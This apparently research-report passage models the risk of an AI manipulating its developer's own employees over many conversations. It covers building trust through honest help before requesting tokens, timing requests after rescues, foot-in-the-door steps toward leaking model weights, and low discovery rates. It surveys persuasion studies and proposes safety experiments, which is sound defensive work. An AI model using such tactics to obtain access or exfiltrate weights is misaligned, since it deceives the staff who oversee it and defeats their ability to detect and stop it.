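AI is very persuasive in experiments, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for large effects in politics and on social media and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this and lost heavily. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing from Republican AI advertising would have led polls to underestimate the Republicans. One campaign used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and 1.7% of the voters it targeted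 replied. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is at most about one targeted voter in 300.

The election results are weak evidence about persuasion, since many other things influenced voters in 2026 and seeing an advertisement made with AI is different from talking to an AI. The response rate is more informative. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion": participants have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Most people outside the laboratory never start the conversation.

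Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once one has it. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48–75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. A chatbot can produce arguments for almost nothing, so if it cuts the total cost by only a quarter to a half, most of the money must go on finding people who will listen.

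The opposing view is that small shifts could compound into large ones with long enough exposure. Li, Jiang and Liu's concern about repeated reassurance and growing personal profiles is an example of this view. So far, the record of AI in politics doesn't count strongly against it, because a voter who ignores a text message has had no conversation, and their unchanged vote isn't evidence of what a hundred conversations would have done.

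Both views can be right about different settings. A campaign struggles to get strangers' attention, which probably explains much of the gap between experiments and elections. An AI doesn't face this obstacle when the target already uses it every morning for work.

### What is different at the office

The most obvious difference is frequency. People in the Rutgers data averaged about one ChatGPT conversation a week, whereas the employee in this report's running example faces 20 attempts every working day. The same topics also recur. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* reports OpenAI figures that sort work-related messages into 165 activities. The ten most common made up 51.1% of these messages in the third quarter of 2026, averaged across 74 countries. The figures leave out enterprise accounts and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and the categories are as broad as "getting information", so they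 don't show how often one belief or request recurs. But an engineer who runs jobs on the same cluster all year will have to think about its permissions many times.

Employees also can't easily stop using the AI. In Talk2AI, seven out of ten registered users were not in the final data, and a voter can delete a text message. But an engineer who stops using the company's AI may fall behind on their work, so the people who would drop out of an experiment remain exposed.

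Frequent contact can make even tiny gains important if they add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee faces 100 attempts a week, each attempt moves them by 0.1 points, and the effect has a half-life of 22 days. If every attempt adds the full 0.1 points, the total effect levels off at 45 points. If the gains shrink as the total approaches a maximum of 50, as in the table above, it levels off at 24. If each conversation only refreshes the effect of the previous one, it stays at 0.1. No published experiment shows which of these is closest to the truth.

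A test of single conversations couldn't detect a gain of 0.1 points. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, the test would need about two million participants to have the usual statistical power, or a few hundred thousand with a very good adjustment for initial opinions. A gain of roughly this size is plausible. If participants in the experiment by Velez and colleagues did discuss the policy every week, and the effects added up with a half-life of 22 days, the result implies a gain of about 0.008 standard deviations per conversation, or 0.2 points on the same scale. An effect that looks negligible after eight weekly conversations could therefore be large after eight weeks of constant use.

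The result depends just as much on the assumed rate of decay. If 60% of every gain disappeared by the next morning, the plateau of 45 points would fall to about 18. Technical work should also limit any build-up, because an engineer may discover that a claim about what a program does is false as soon as they run it.

Such checks help only if people use them. In political conversations studied at Rutgers University, users asked ChatGPT for evidence in 0.22% of cases and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. When they disputed an answer, they mostly restated a view they already held. Engineers have more reason to check an AI's work than people chatting about politics, but a capable AI could concentrate on claims that no test will expose, such as the claim that a broad permission is normal at other companies.

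Checks also have to be frequent to stop a build-up from 100 attempts a week. In the illustration with shrinking gains, removing the whole effect once a month would lower its peak only from 24 points to 20, while removing it every week would lower the peak to 8.

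## Trust, and whether it leads people to act

An AI can also prepare for a harmful request without arguing for anything. If it does good work for months, an employee may come to trust its judgement in general, expecting that it knows what it is talking about and means well. This trust makes the employee easier to manipulate on any subject, whereas a false belief about a backup service does so only on matters that involve that service. A developer who tracked only people's opinions on particular claims would not notice trust growing.

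An employee's trust in an AI can grow through conversations that no test would count as manipulation attempts. If the AI finds a real bug and explains it correctly, the conversation does not increase n in the compounding formula, even if the AI helped only so that the employee would believe the AI later.

### Fifty useful conversations and one request

Suppose 0.1% of strangers would give the AI an access token if it asked, but 3% of employees would after 50 useful and honest conversations. If the AI helps an employee 50 times and then asks once, the risk is 3%, but a developer could get other figures by counting differently.

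| What counts as a trial (illustration) | Trials | Success rate | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, with the rate for strangers | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Every conversation, with the rate for strangers | 51 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| The whole series | 1 | 3% | 3% |

Counting every conversation can underestimate the risk, even though it looks cautious. It gives a high enough figure here only because the number of conversations was greater than 30, the factor by which the success rate rose. If 20 useful conversations had won the same trust, this method would have given 2.1%, which is too low.

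The preparation and the request are one trial spread over 51 conversations. The exact formula can describe it, with a hazard of zero for the first 50 conversations and 3% for the last. But a developer can't learn the 3% from a test on strangers. A random sample of conversations from the deployment wouldn't reveal much either, because 50 out of 51 contain only good advice.

Waiting to ask reduces the AI's chance of success only slightly. In 5,000 conversations with one employee, it could complete 98 such series. If refusals did not damage trust and the series were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 95%, compared with 99.3% if it asked in every conversation and succeeded at the strangers' rate. It would make 98 requests instead of 5,000, so there would be far fewer for anyone to notice.

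### What a good record adds

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether a record of honest advice makes a later lie more convincing. Psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. Only some students found out the correct answer after each conversation.

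| Record in the first four conversations | Accepted the final lie, with feedback | Accepted it, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

These figures come from the third of four experiments, which had 420 participants. About half had conversations with the AI, and the rest saw only a one-line message with its answer. Among those in the message group who received feedback, 25% accepted a false answer from an AI that had always been right, and 6% accepted one from an AI that had always been wrong. The message contained no argument, so this difference must come from the AI's record.

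Feedback protected students from a bad adviser but made them more vulnerable to one that had been honest until then. The gap between 67% and 38% is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Engineers get this kind of feedback whenever they run the AI's code and it works. Checking the AI's work limits the spread of false claims, but it also lets an AI that rarely lies build a verified record of honesty.

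Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment, which ended with a question the students were unsure about, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times.

Students in the study by Jones and colleagues relied heavily on the AI from the start, and their reliance mostly fell when they saw errors. The researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to trust the AI only after it had proved reliable. The finding is mildly reassuring for a developer who tests only first conversations, because if new users already trust the AI, there is less trust left to gain in later ones. But the result in the table suggests that a verified record still adds a good deal when people feel sure of their own answer, as most employees presumably do about sharing access tokens.

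The conversations lasted little more than a minute in the first experiment, and all five dealt with the same kind of question. Nobody has shown that trust an AI earns by helping with debugging carries over to a request for a token. The evidence on who is vulnerable also conflicts. In Talk2AI, people who enjoyed thinking were more susceptible to the AI, whereas Jones and colleagues found that such people were the most resistant.

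### When the AI makes a visible mistake

If the employee catches the AI in a lie, the hazard should fall, but perhaps not by much. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, all students received feedback. In the first conversation, the AI that was always wrong persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it, and in the fourth it persuaded 35%. But in the fifth, which was about a question they were unsure of, it persuaded 61%.

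The students knew that this AI was often wrong, but not why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9). An employee who catches a lie may therefore report it as a bug, or not report it, and keep using the AI.

People have reacted more harshly to simpler tools, often abandoning an algorithm after even a minor mistake and judging it more severely than they judged a human adviser. This pattern is known as algorithm aversion. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar reaction to generative AI. In the study, 577 Americans saw ten diagrams made by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

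The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool's record was a fair guide to its future performance, the chance was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. Between one error and five, bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. Mistakes on easy diagrams, which might look more alarming, didn't lower bids significantly more than mistakes on hard ones.

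A failed manipulation attempt may not look like a mistake to the employee. If the AI asks for a token and the employee refuses, the AI can apologise and suggest a safer method, which might even strengthen the employee's trust.

### A week of friendly messages

In romance-baiting scams, criminals befriend a stranger online, gain their trust over weeks or months and then steer them to a fraudulent investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders and mapped the roles of the roughly 300 staff at one operation in Myanmar. About 87% of those staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, and senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money.

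Criminals would probably not spend so much on preparation if asking strangers for money worked just as well. But operators use the preparation both to build trust and to drop people who are sceptical, poor or slow to reply. A high success rate at the end may therefore partly reflect whom they kept talking to, rather than how much anybody changed.

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days and were asked to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a trained human and the other was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, instructed not to reveal that it was an AI. Participants believed that both were human. On the seventh day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Of the participants, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's.

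These percentages correspond to about ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but the evidence is thin. Everybody received both requests, so a paired test compares those who installed only the AI's app with those who installed only the human's. An exact two-sided test reaches the usual 5% level only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The apps also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the human a puzzle app. Another ten people enrolled but withdrew before the end.

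Many people complied with the request to install the app after a week of building trust, but the experiment doesn't show how much the week added, because no group received the request without the week of conversation. Some might have installed the app on the first day, since it was harmless and the request came as part of a university study. Participants trusted the AI more than the human on an overall score (p = 0.007), but they also sent the AI 70–80% of their messages, so it had more opportunity to persuade them.

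The preparation was hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations of this type and ran three commercial content filters on them. None of the filters correctly identified any conversation as a scam. One of them, Llama Guard 3, had flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but these conversations were only friendly. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, each time because it misclassified an innocent message.

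### Four weeks with a warmer AI

A longer and much larger pair of trials measured how people's feelings about an AI change with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults signed up for five to ten minutes of conversation every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Both groups talked to Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers had shifted its internal activations to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, using five settings from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm).

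Some effects of warmth faded. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Participants' sense that the AI understood them also declined, by 1.7 points a week across all settings, and faster with the warmer versions.

Participants instead grew more attached to the AI. Their sadness when each week's conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week, and rose faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. People who had used a relationship-seeking version also scored 5.8 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

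Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking participants whether they wanted to consult the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. The topic made a bigger difference, as participants who talked about personal matters scored 7.2 points higher than those who debated policy in the first week and 10.1 points higher in the fourth.

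Appeal and attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, so a developer who tested only an extremely friendly AI could underestimate the influence of a moderately friendly one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of 0.28, already fairly close to the peak.

None of the participants received a harmful request, so the trials can't show which of these feelings would make someone comply. The hazard may be highest in the first week if compliance depends on how engaging the AI is, or rise all month if it depends on attachment. Neither may matter much at work, where people probably judge an AI mainly by its usefulness. Warmth had almost no effect on how helpful participants found the AI, and that didn't change over the four weeks.

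### Small favours before large ones

An employee may also become more willing to agree because they have agreed before. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, which Freedman and Fraser (1966) tested in *Compliance without Pressure*. Three days after people had done a small favour, researchers made a much larger request, to visit their home. According to *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), which restates the results, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of people who received only the large request.

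Two other groups help to separate commitment from familiarity. The large request was accepted by 33.3% of those who had agreed to the favour but not carried it out, and by 27.8% of those who had only become familiar with the researchers. The second figure is only slightly higher than the rate among people with no earlier contact. In this experiment, people were more likely to accept because they had done something for the researchers, not because they knew them.

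Later studies found a much smaller effect. A meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), put it at a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If about half of people agree to the large request, that is a difference of 17 percentage points, such as 58.5% versus 41.5%. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, a direct replication, notes that no later study has reproduced the original effect size. In 2003, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland.

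The delay between the two requests didn't affect the size of the effect in the meta-analysis. A small favour from an employee could therefore still help the AI after an argument from the same conversation has stopped persuading them, although the studies don't show whether this holds over months. Freedman and Fraser also found the effect when different people made the two requests, and *When Manipulation Backfires* (Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger, 1999) found it in all but one combination of delay and requester. Replacing the AI model may therefore not undo commitments that an employee made to the old one.

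Other conditions fit the workplace less well. The meta-analysis found that the technique needed a prosocial topic and that its success depended on whether people received an incentive for the first request. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* explains that people feel committed when they act freely and have no reason other than goodwill. An engineer who lets the AI read some logs usually does so because the task requires it. A small favour can also replace a larger one if people feel they have done enough. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) lists reactance, the urge to resist pressure, among the processes the technique can set off.

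In the staged transfer of model weights, where every step had the same 5% chance, the foot-in-the-door effect would make later steps more likely and reactance would make them less likely. An average correlation of 0.17 doesn't show which effect would be stronger in a particular company.

### Changed minds and signed petitions

Most evidence on how long AI persuasion lasts and whether it accumulates is about opinions, but a safety case depends on what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions. Across two studies with 14,779 UK adults, an AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, for instance on nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. Signing meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the share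 who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the least effective way to get a signature (+16.2 points). Leading them through a series of growing commitments, much like the foot-in-the-door technique within one conversation, increased signatures by 20.6 points.

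These correlations are weaker evidence than the large samples suggest, because one compares 15 conditions and the other eight, not thousands of people. By a standard approximation, their 95% confidence intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79. Any relationship is also hard to detect because the effects on signing differed little between strategies (from 16.2 to 23.7 points). Opinions may still affect acts, but a developer can't assume, as the earlier illustration of a rising hazard did, that whatever moves an opinion by ten points also raises the chance of a harmful act.

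Even if changes in opinion accumulated over many conversations, the hazard might stay flat. A study in which opinions hardly moved also can't rule out a rising hazard, because the AI may get people to act without changing their minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for that possibility. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already supported it. The equivalent at work would be an engineer who has long considered the review rules excessive. An AI would only have to suggest that today is a good day to skip the review, without changing the engineer's opinion of the rules.

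### One moment is enough

The AI needs to influence an employee only once to get them to do something irreversible. In the exact formula, changes in the employee's opinion after the first success can't lower the total risk, so retention matters only after a failed attempt. In the donation experiment, Save the Children kept the money even though the AI's effect was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

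An AI also needs an employee's trust to be high only at the moment it asks, not on average. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee's chance of giving in to a request is normally 0.01%, but rises to 2% for an hour after the AI has rescued them from a serious outage. If this happens ten times in a year of 2,000 working hours, ten requests made at random times carry a total risk of about 0.2%, while ten requests made just after the rescues carry a risk of 18%. A survey of the employee's average trust would give almost the same result in a year without outages.

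An AI's influence over an employee can fade with time, and a company can restore some of the protection this offers by making the act reversible for a while. For example, it could require employees to confirm a transfer the next morning. If 1% of employees would approve the transfer on the spot and 40% of those would still approve it a day later, the risk would fall to 0.4%. But the AI must not be able to discuss the transfer with them before they confirm, or it could renew its influence.

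### From a petition to a breach of duty

Signing a petition, installing an app and answering a quiz question require very little of people. Even among small acts, the AI's influence seemed weaker when the act required more. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points, but the share of a cash bonus that people donated by only 4.9 points. In a tedious task where participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the cause, the AI added 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer significant when one of the petitions was excluded. The measures aren't directly comparable, but the pattern is what one would expect if people are harder to influence when an act takes more effort or money.

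People do follow an AI's advice on more serious matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported acting on an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But such advice usually serves the person's own interests, while leaking a password breaks a rule, harms the employer and could get the employee fired.

The effects measured in these experiments are also hard to apply to a developer's case mathematically, because large shares of people comply even without the influence under study, whereas a developer may be dealing with a success rate of 0.1%. Adding the trust experiment's 29-point difference (38% versus 67%) would turn 0.1% into about 29%, which is hardly credible. A developer could instead multiply the odds by the same factor as in the experiment, or use a threshold model, in which resistance follows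 a bell curve and trust lowers everyone's resistance by the same amount.

| Influence (illustrative extrapolation) | Compliance without it | Compliance with it | 0.1% becomes, same odds ratio | 0.1% becomes, threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback that confirms an honest record, Jones and colleagues | 38% | 67% | 0.33% | 0.95% |
| Small favour first, Freedman and Fraser | 22.2% | 52.8% | 0.39% | 1.2% |
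| Small favour first, meta-analysis | 41.5% | 58.5% | 0.20% | 0.39% |

Both methods reproduce the experimental results exactly, but their predictions for trust differ almost threefold. Over 100 independent requests, a success rate of 0.1% per request gives a 9.5% chance of at least one success, 0.33% gives 28% and 0.95% gives 62%. Experiments in which a third or half of people comply can't show which method is correct when the rate is 0.1%.

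How serious an act seems to the employee matters more to this question than how serious it is. Someone who knows they are leaking model weights must overcome training, loyalty and fear of dismissal, and experiments on signing petitions give a developer almost no evidence about whether they would. But an AI that the employee trusts can describe the same transfer as a routine backup. The decision then feels no more serious than installing an app, so experiments with small acts become more relevant.

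## Better formulas and the experiments they need

To turn a test result into a yearly risk, a developer needs a formula in which each attempt's chance of success depends on the employee and on the influence left over from earlier conversations. The formula should also include the chance that somebody notices what the AI is doing and ends the attempts. Such a formula is easy to write down, but most of the values it needs are unknown.

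### A hazard that grows with influence

The exact formula multiplies the chances that each attempt fails, but the developer has to supply the hazards. One way is to let leftover influence multiply the employee's odds of giving in. (Odds are p/(1 − p). They almost equal p when p is small, and a probability calculated from them can't exceed 100%.) Let x be the influence an employee carries into an attempt, counted in conversations' worth, and r the share of influence that survives until the next attempt. Then

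x_next = r × (x + 1)

odds of success = starting odds × m^x

One conversation's worth of influence multiplies the odds by m. If m is 1, the hazard stays constant, as in the compounding formula. If m is below 1, earlier attempts make the employee more resistant.

The table gives the chance of at least one success in 100 further attempts on an employee who starts at p = 0.1% and whose leftover influence has levelled off at five conversations' worth. Weekly attempts would produce this plateau if influence had a half-life of about 27 days. The last two columns instead use the earlier beta distribution, in which the average starting rate is also 0.1% but most people start far below it.

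| Multiplier m (illustration) | Hazard for a start of 0.1% | One employee, all alike | One employee, people differ | Ten employees, people differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 0.37% | 31% | 14% | 79% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 96% | 30% | 97% |

Nobody has measured this multiplier for employees, so a developer can't say which row applies. The quiz experiment on students by Jones, Wong and colleagues offers only a very rough comparison. Feedback on an honest record raised the share of students who accepted the AI's final lie from 38% to 67%. If the four earlier conversations contributed equally, each multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.35.

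The height of the plateau matters as much as the multiplier, because the two enter the formula only as m^x. If influence levelled off at ten units instead of five, a multiplier of 1.3 would give a 75% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, instead of 31%. The build-up phase matters less. If an employee starts with no leftover influence and the plateau is five units, the chance is 30% with a multiplier of 1.3 and 94% with a multiplier of 2.

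Differences between people considerably lower the risk from one employee, because most people in this distribution start with such low odds of being manipulated that even a 32-fold increase leaves them hard to manipulate. Most of that reduction disappears with ten employees.

These differences also make it hard to estimate m from records of ordinary use. With the beta distribution in the table, the average hazard halves over 100 attempts even if nobody changes. If a company's records showed a constant success rate over those 100 attempts, it might conclude that influence doesn't accumulate, even though each remaining employee had become at least twice as easy to manipulate.

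### When discovery ends the series

So far, the AI could go on trying for as long as it liked. In practice an employee may notice an attempt and report it. Let d, the discovery rate, be the chance per attempt that this happens and the series ends. Each attempt then ends in success with chance p, in discovery with chance d, or in neither, in which case the AI can try again. To succeed at attempt t, the AI needs t − 1 attempts that end in neither and then a success, which has the probability p × (1 − p − d)^(t−1). Adding this up over all t gives

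chance of eventual success = p / (p + d)

With p = 0.1% and d = 1%, the chance of a success is about 9%, however many attempts the AI is willing to make. The compounding formula gives 99.3% for 5,000 attempts. Discovery also allows a higher p for the same total risk. For a total risk of one in a million, p has to be about a millionth of d, or 1 in 100 million here. This is 50 times the compounding formula's limit of 2 in 10 billion for 5,000 attempts, but still far too low to test directly.

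The result extends to rates that change. If success is at most k times as likely as discovery at every attempt, the chance of eventual success is at most k/(k + 1). A developer therefore needs to know that the ratio stays low in later conversations as well as in the first, but not how many attempts there will be.

Accumulated influence can violate this condition. If the hazard has risen to 0.37%, as it does with a multiplier of 1.3, and d is still 1%, the chance of eventual success is 27%. With a multiplier of 2, the chance is 76%. If the employee doesn't notice the influence, d is zero and there is no cap.

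Honest help has a similar effect, because it leaves nothing to discover. In the earlier example, 50 useful conversations raised the chance that an employee hands over a token from 0.1% to 3%. Only the final request can expose the AI. If the employee reports 1% of such requests, and the AI can start again after an unreported refusal, the chance of eventual success is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Applying the 1% risk to each of the 51 conversations would overstate the chance of discovery by counting that risk 51 times instead of once.

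An average discovery rate can also be misleading. Suppose p is 0.1% for everybody, but d is 1.9% for half of employees and 0.1% for the other half. The average d is 1%, which gives a risk of 9%. The correct figure is 27.5%, because the AI succeeds half the time with the less watchful group. The cap also assumes that a report ends the AI's attempts on everyone. If it ends only the attempts on the person who reported them, and each of ten employees has a 9% risk, the chance that the AI succeeds with at least one of them is 61%.

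A developer would thus have to measure d as carefully as p, and in the same people. Paid participants at home are a poor source of data on d because they have no colleagues to ask and no security team to inform, and they may assume a strange request is part of the study.

### An experiment on exposure

To measure the multiplier, researchers would have to control how much contact people have with the AI before it asks for something. They could randomly assign people to 0, 1, 5 or 20 conversations in which the AI tries to influence them but doesn't make the request, and then have it make the same request to everyone. Nobody could give in early and drop out of the comparison, so the share of each group that complies would be the hazard at that level of contact.

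A second set of participants should have the same number of conversations with an AI that only helps them. If 20 conversations raise compliance by the same amount in both sets, familiarity or trust is enough to explain the rise, and a count of manipulation attempts alone would miss it. If compliance rises only after attempts at influence, the developer can leave ordinary conversations out of n. A developer who cares only about the total could skip this comparison, but wouldn't know which conversations to count in a different deployment.

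The delay before the request should vary too, for instance between one day and one month. The one-day groups would help fill the gap that follow-up studies of AI persuasion left in the first two weeks. Comparing 5 conversations with 20 would show whether influence levels off. A small extra group should receive and refuse a similar request earlier, because refusing may itself make people more wary or more willing.

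If about 5% of newcomers comply with the request, the experiment needs about 435 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. The main design has 12 groups that combine three amounts of exposure, two kinds of contact and two delays, plus one group with no earlier conversations. It therefore needs 5,655 people, who would have about 51,000 conversations.

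This is ambitious but feasible. The single-session studies by Akbulut and colleagues had more participants, and Kirk and colleagues have already run a trial with 20 sessions per person, paying £12 an hour plus bonuses. At £12 an hour, 51,000 conversations of five to ten minutes would cost about £50,000–100,000, not counting questionnaires, bonuses and administration.

Dropout could bias the comparison, since people who find the AI irritating are more likely to leave during 20 conversations than during one. To reduce this problem, researchers could keep everyone in the study for the same four weeks and give those with fewer conversations other tasks. They should also report compliance for everyone they assigned to a group, and calculate it separately under different assumptions about the people who left.

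A result of "no significant difference" would not rule out a meaningful difference in risk. If 5% complied in each of two groups of 435, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would still reach about 1.8. With a starting rate of 0.1% per attempt, an odds ratio that high would raise the risk over 100 attempts from 9.5% to 17%. A safety case should therefore use the upper end of the interval rather than assume the groups have the same risk.

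### From a 5% request to a 0.1% request

The developer is worried about a request that hardly anybody accepts, but testing one directly would take a very large experiment. Detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 people per group, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. Researchers will therefore have to test a request that a fair number of people accept and extrapolate to the rarer case.

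An increase from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds by 2.1. The same factor raises a rate of 0.1% to 0.21%, while the threshold model used earlier for trust raises it to 0.32%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is then 19% or 27%. The two models' results differ much less here than they did for experiments in which a third or half of people complied, which is a good reason to choose a request that few people accept.

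Researchers could also test several requests of differing seriousness, accepted by perhaps 20%, 5% and 1% of newcomers, and check which model predicts the results for the least accepted request from the results for the other two. Acceptance rates between 1% and 0.1% would remain untested, but the developer could choose between the models based on evidence rather than convenience.

### Count people, not conversations

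A developer might hope to save money by holding many conversations with a few volunteers. The result would be much weaker than the number of conversations suggests, because a person's responses tend to resemble one another. If each person has k conversations and ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes from the same person, then

effective sample size = number of conversations / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

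If 50 people have 100 conversations each (k = 100) and the correlation is 0.05, the 5,000 conversations provide as much information about the average success rate as 840 independent ones. More conversations with the same people add little, because the effective number can never exceed 50/0.05, or 1,000.

A correlation of 0.05 is not extreme, since the repeat clicking in the university's phishing campaigns implies a correlation of about 0.11, although part of that may be an after-effect of the first click. The correlation could be much smaller for rarer outcomes. The developer can't estimate it from a test with no successes and would have to take the figure from somewhere else.

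If all 5,000 attempts fail, treating them as independent puts p below 0.1% with 99% confidence, and the model passes the example threshold of Dassanayake and colleagues. But the test included only 50 people. If a share s of the population would give in at some point in such a series, the chance that none of the 50 does is (1 − s)^50, which falls to 1% when s is 8.8%. The test therefore shows, with 99% confidence, only that fewer than 8.8% of people would give in. In a company with 1,000 similar employees, up to 88 could still give in.

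The main advantage of this second calculation is that it makes no assumption about how one person's attempts depend on one another. It treats the whole series as a single trial, so the result includes any effects of accumulation, trust and irritation. To show in this way that fewer than 0.1% of people give in during a series, a developer would need to put 4,603 people through the whole series. For the illustrative year of 5,000 attempts per person, that would be 23 million conversations. Shorter series are feasible, but they don't show what happens after they end unless the hazard has visibly levelled off.

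### A test with a work task and a hidden side task

The experiment on exposure needs a request that resembles a harmful act at work. Dassanayake and colleagues outline a suitable setup. A participant works on a primary task with an AI assistant, such as debugging code or drawing a conclusion from many documents. The AI has a hidden side task that requires the participant to do one specific thing, such as disclosing a password or running a command with special privileges. The test can stop once the participant does this, because the AI doesn't have to complete the side task.

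The act must seem harmful enough that people won't do it without manipulation, but not so unthinkable that nobody will do it, because then the test couldn't distinguish a persuasive model from an unpersuasive one. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that an act with only small consequences should at least look suspicious. They also want results for different tasks, tools and participants, and a separate test for each type of manipulation. Meeting the 99% threshold on just one task for each of their three main types (incentives, persuasion and deception) would take 13,809 participants in total.

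The outline resembles a manipulation attack much more than a petition or a quiz does, and it clearly defines when an attack succeeds, which the compounding formula needs. But it doesn't specify how long participants should have worked with the AI beforehand. Dassanayake and colleagues ask for users who are representative of the company's employees. That requirement should rule out people who have never used the AI, since a typical employee may have used it for months.

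Testers could easily add exposure by having participants work on primary tasks for between zero and 20 sessions before the AI receives its side task. They should also record smaller concessions, such as permission to read a configuration file.

### What developers tested in 2026

The tests that developers have published measure something else. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory warning level for models that can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions with the model". This wording could include effects that accumulate over repeated interactions. But in the test that Akbulut and colleagues ran for Gemini 3 Pro, people from crowd-working platforms each had one conversation of at least five exchanges. Google DeepMind (2026) divides the procedure into phases before, during and after the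 conversation, and participants gave their new opinions and made their choices straight away.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that results from one setting didn't reliably predict results in another. The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and 22 of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and those from Britain or the United States showed significant differences. If results differ this much between groups of paid participants, a developer can't assume they apply to its own engineers.

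The Google framework lists manipulation under misuse, where a person uses the model to harm others. For misuse risks, Google requires a review of deployment safeguards only before external deployment. The framework's separate misalignment levels cover high-risk internal use, but their definitions refer to stealth, situational awareness and AI research rather than manipulation. Neither part therefore has a specific test for an AI that manipulates the company's own staff.

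Anthropic comes closer to the right question in its definitions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the second tier of manipulation risk if it can run deceptive influence operations with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust, and to manipulate beliefs over a long period without the target's awareness. (These tiers belong to Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* doesn't list manipulation among the thresholds of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main policy on catastrophic risks.)

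To test this, Anthropic had a version of the model with reduced safety training run a campaign of several weeks on simulated social media. In one scenario, the model tried to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other, to inflame divisions between social groups. The median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range for the second tier. Anthropic still rated the result inconclusive, partly because the scores were close to the maximum and other copies of Claude played the targets. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that only human participants can show whether people come to trust the model and whether a change in belief lasts, which are two of the main unknowns in the hazard.

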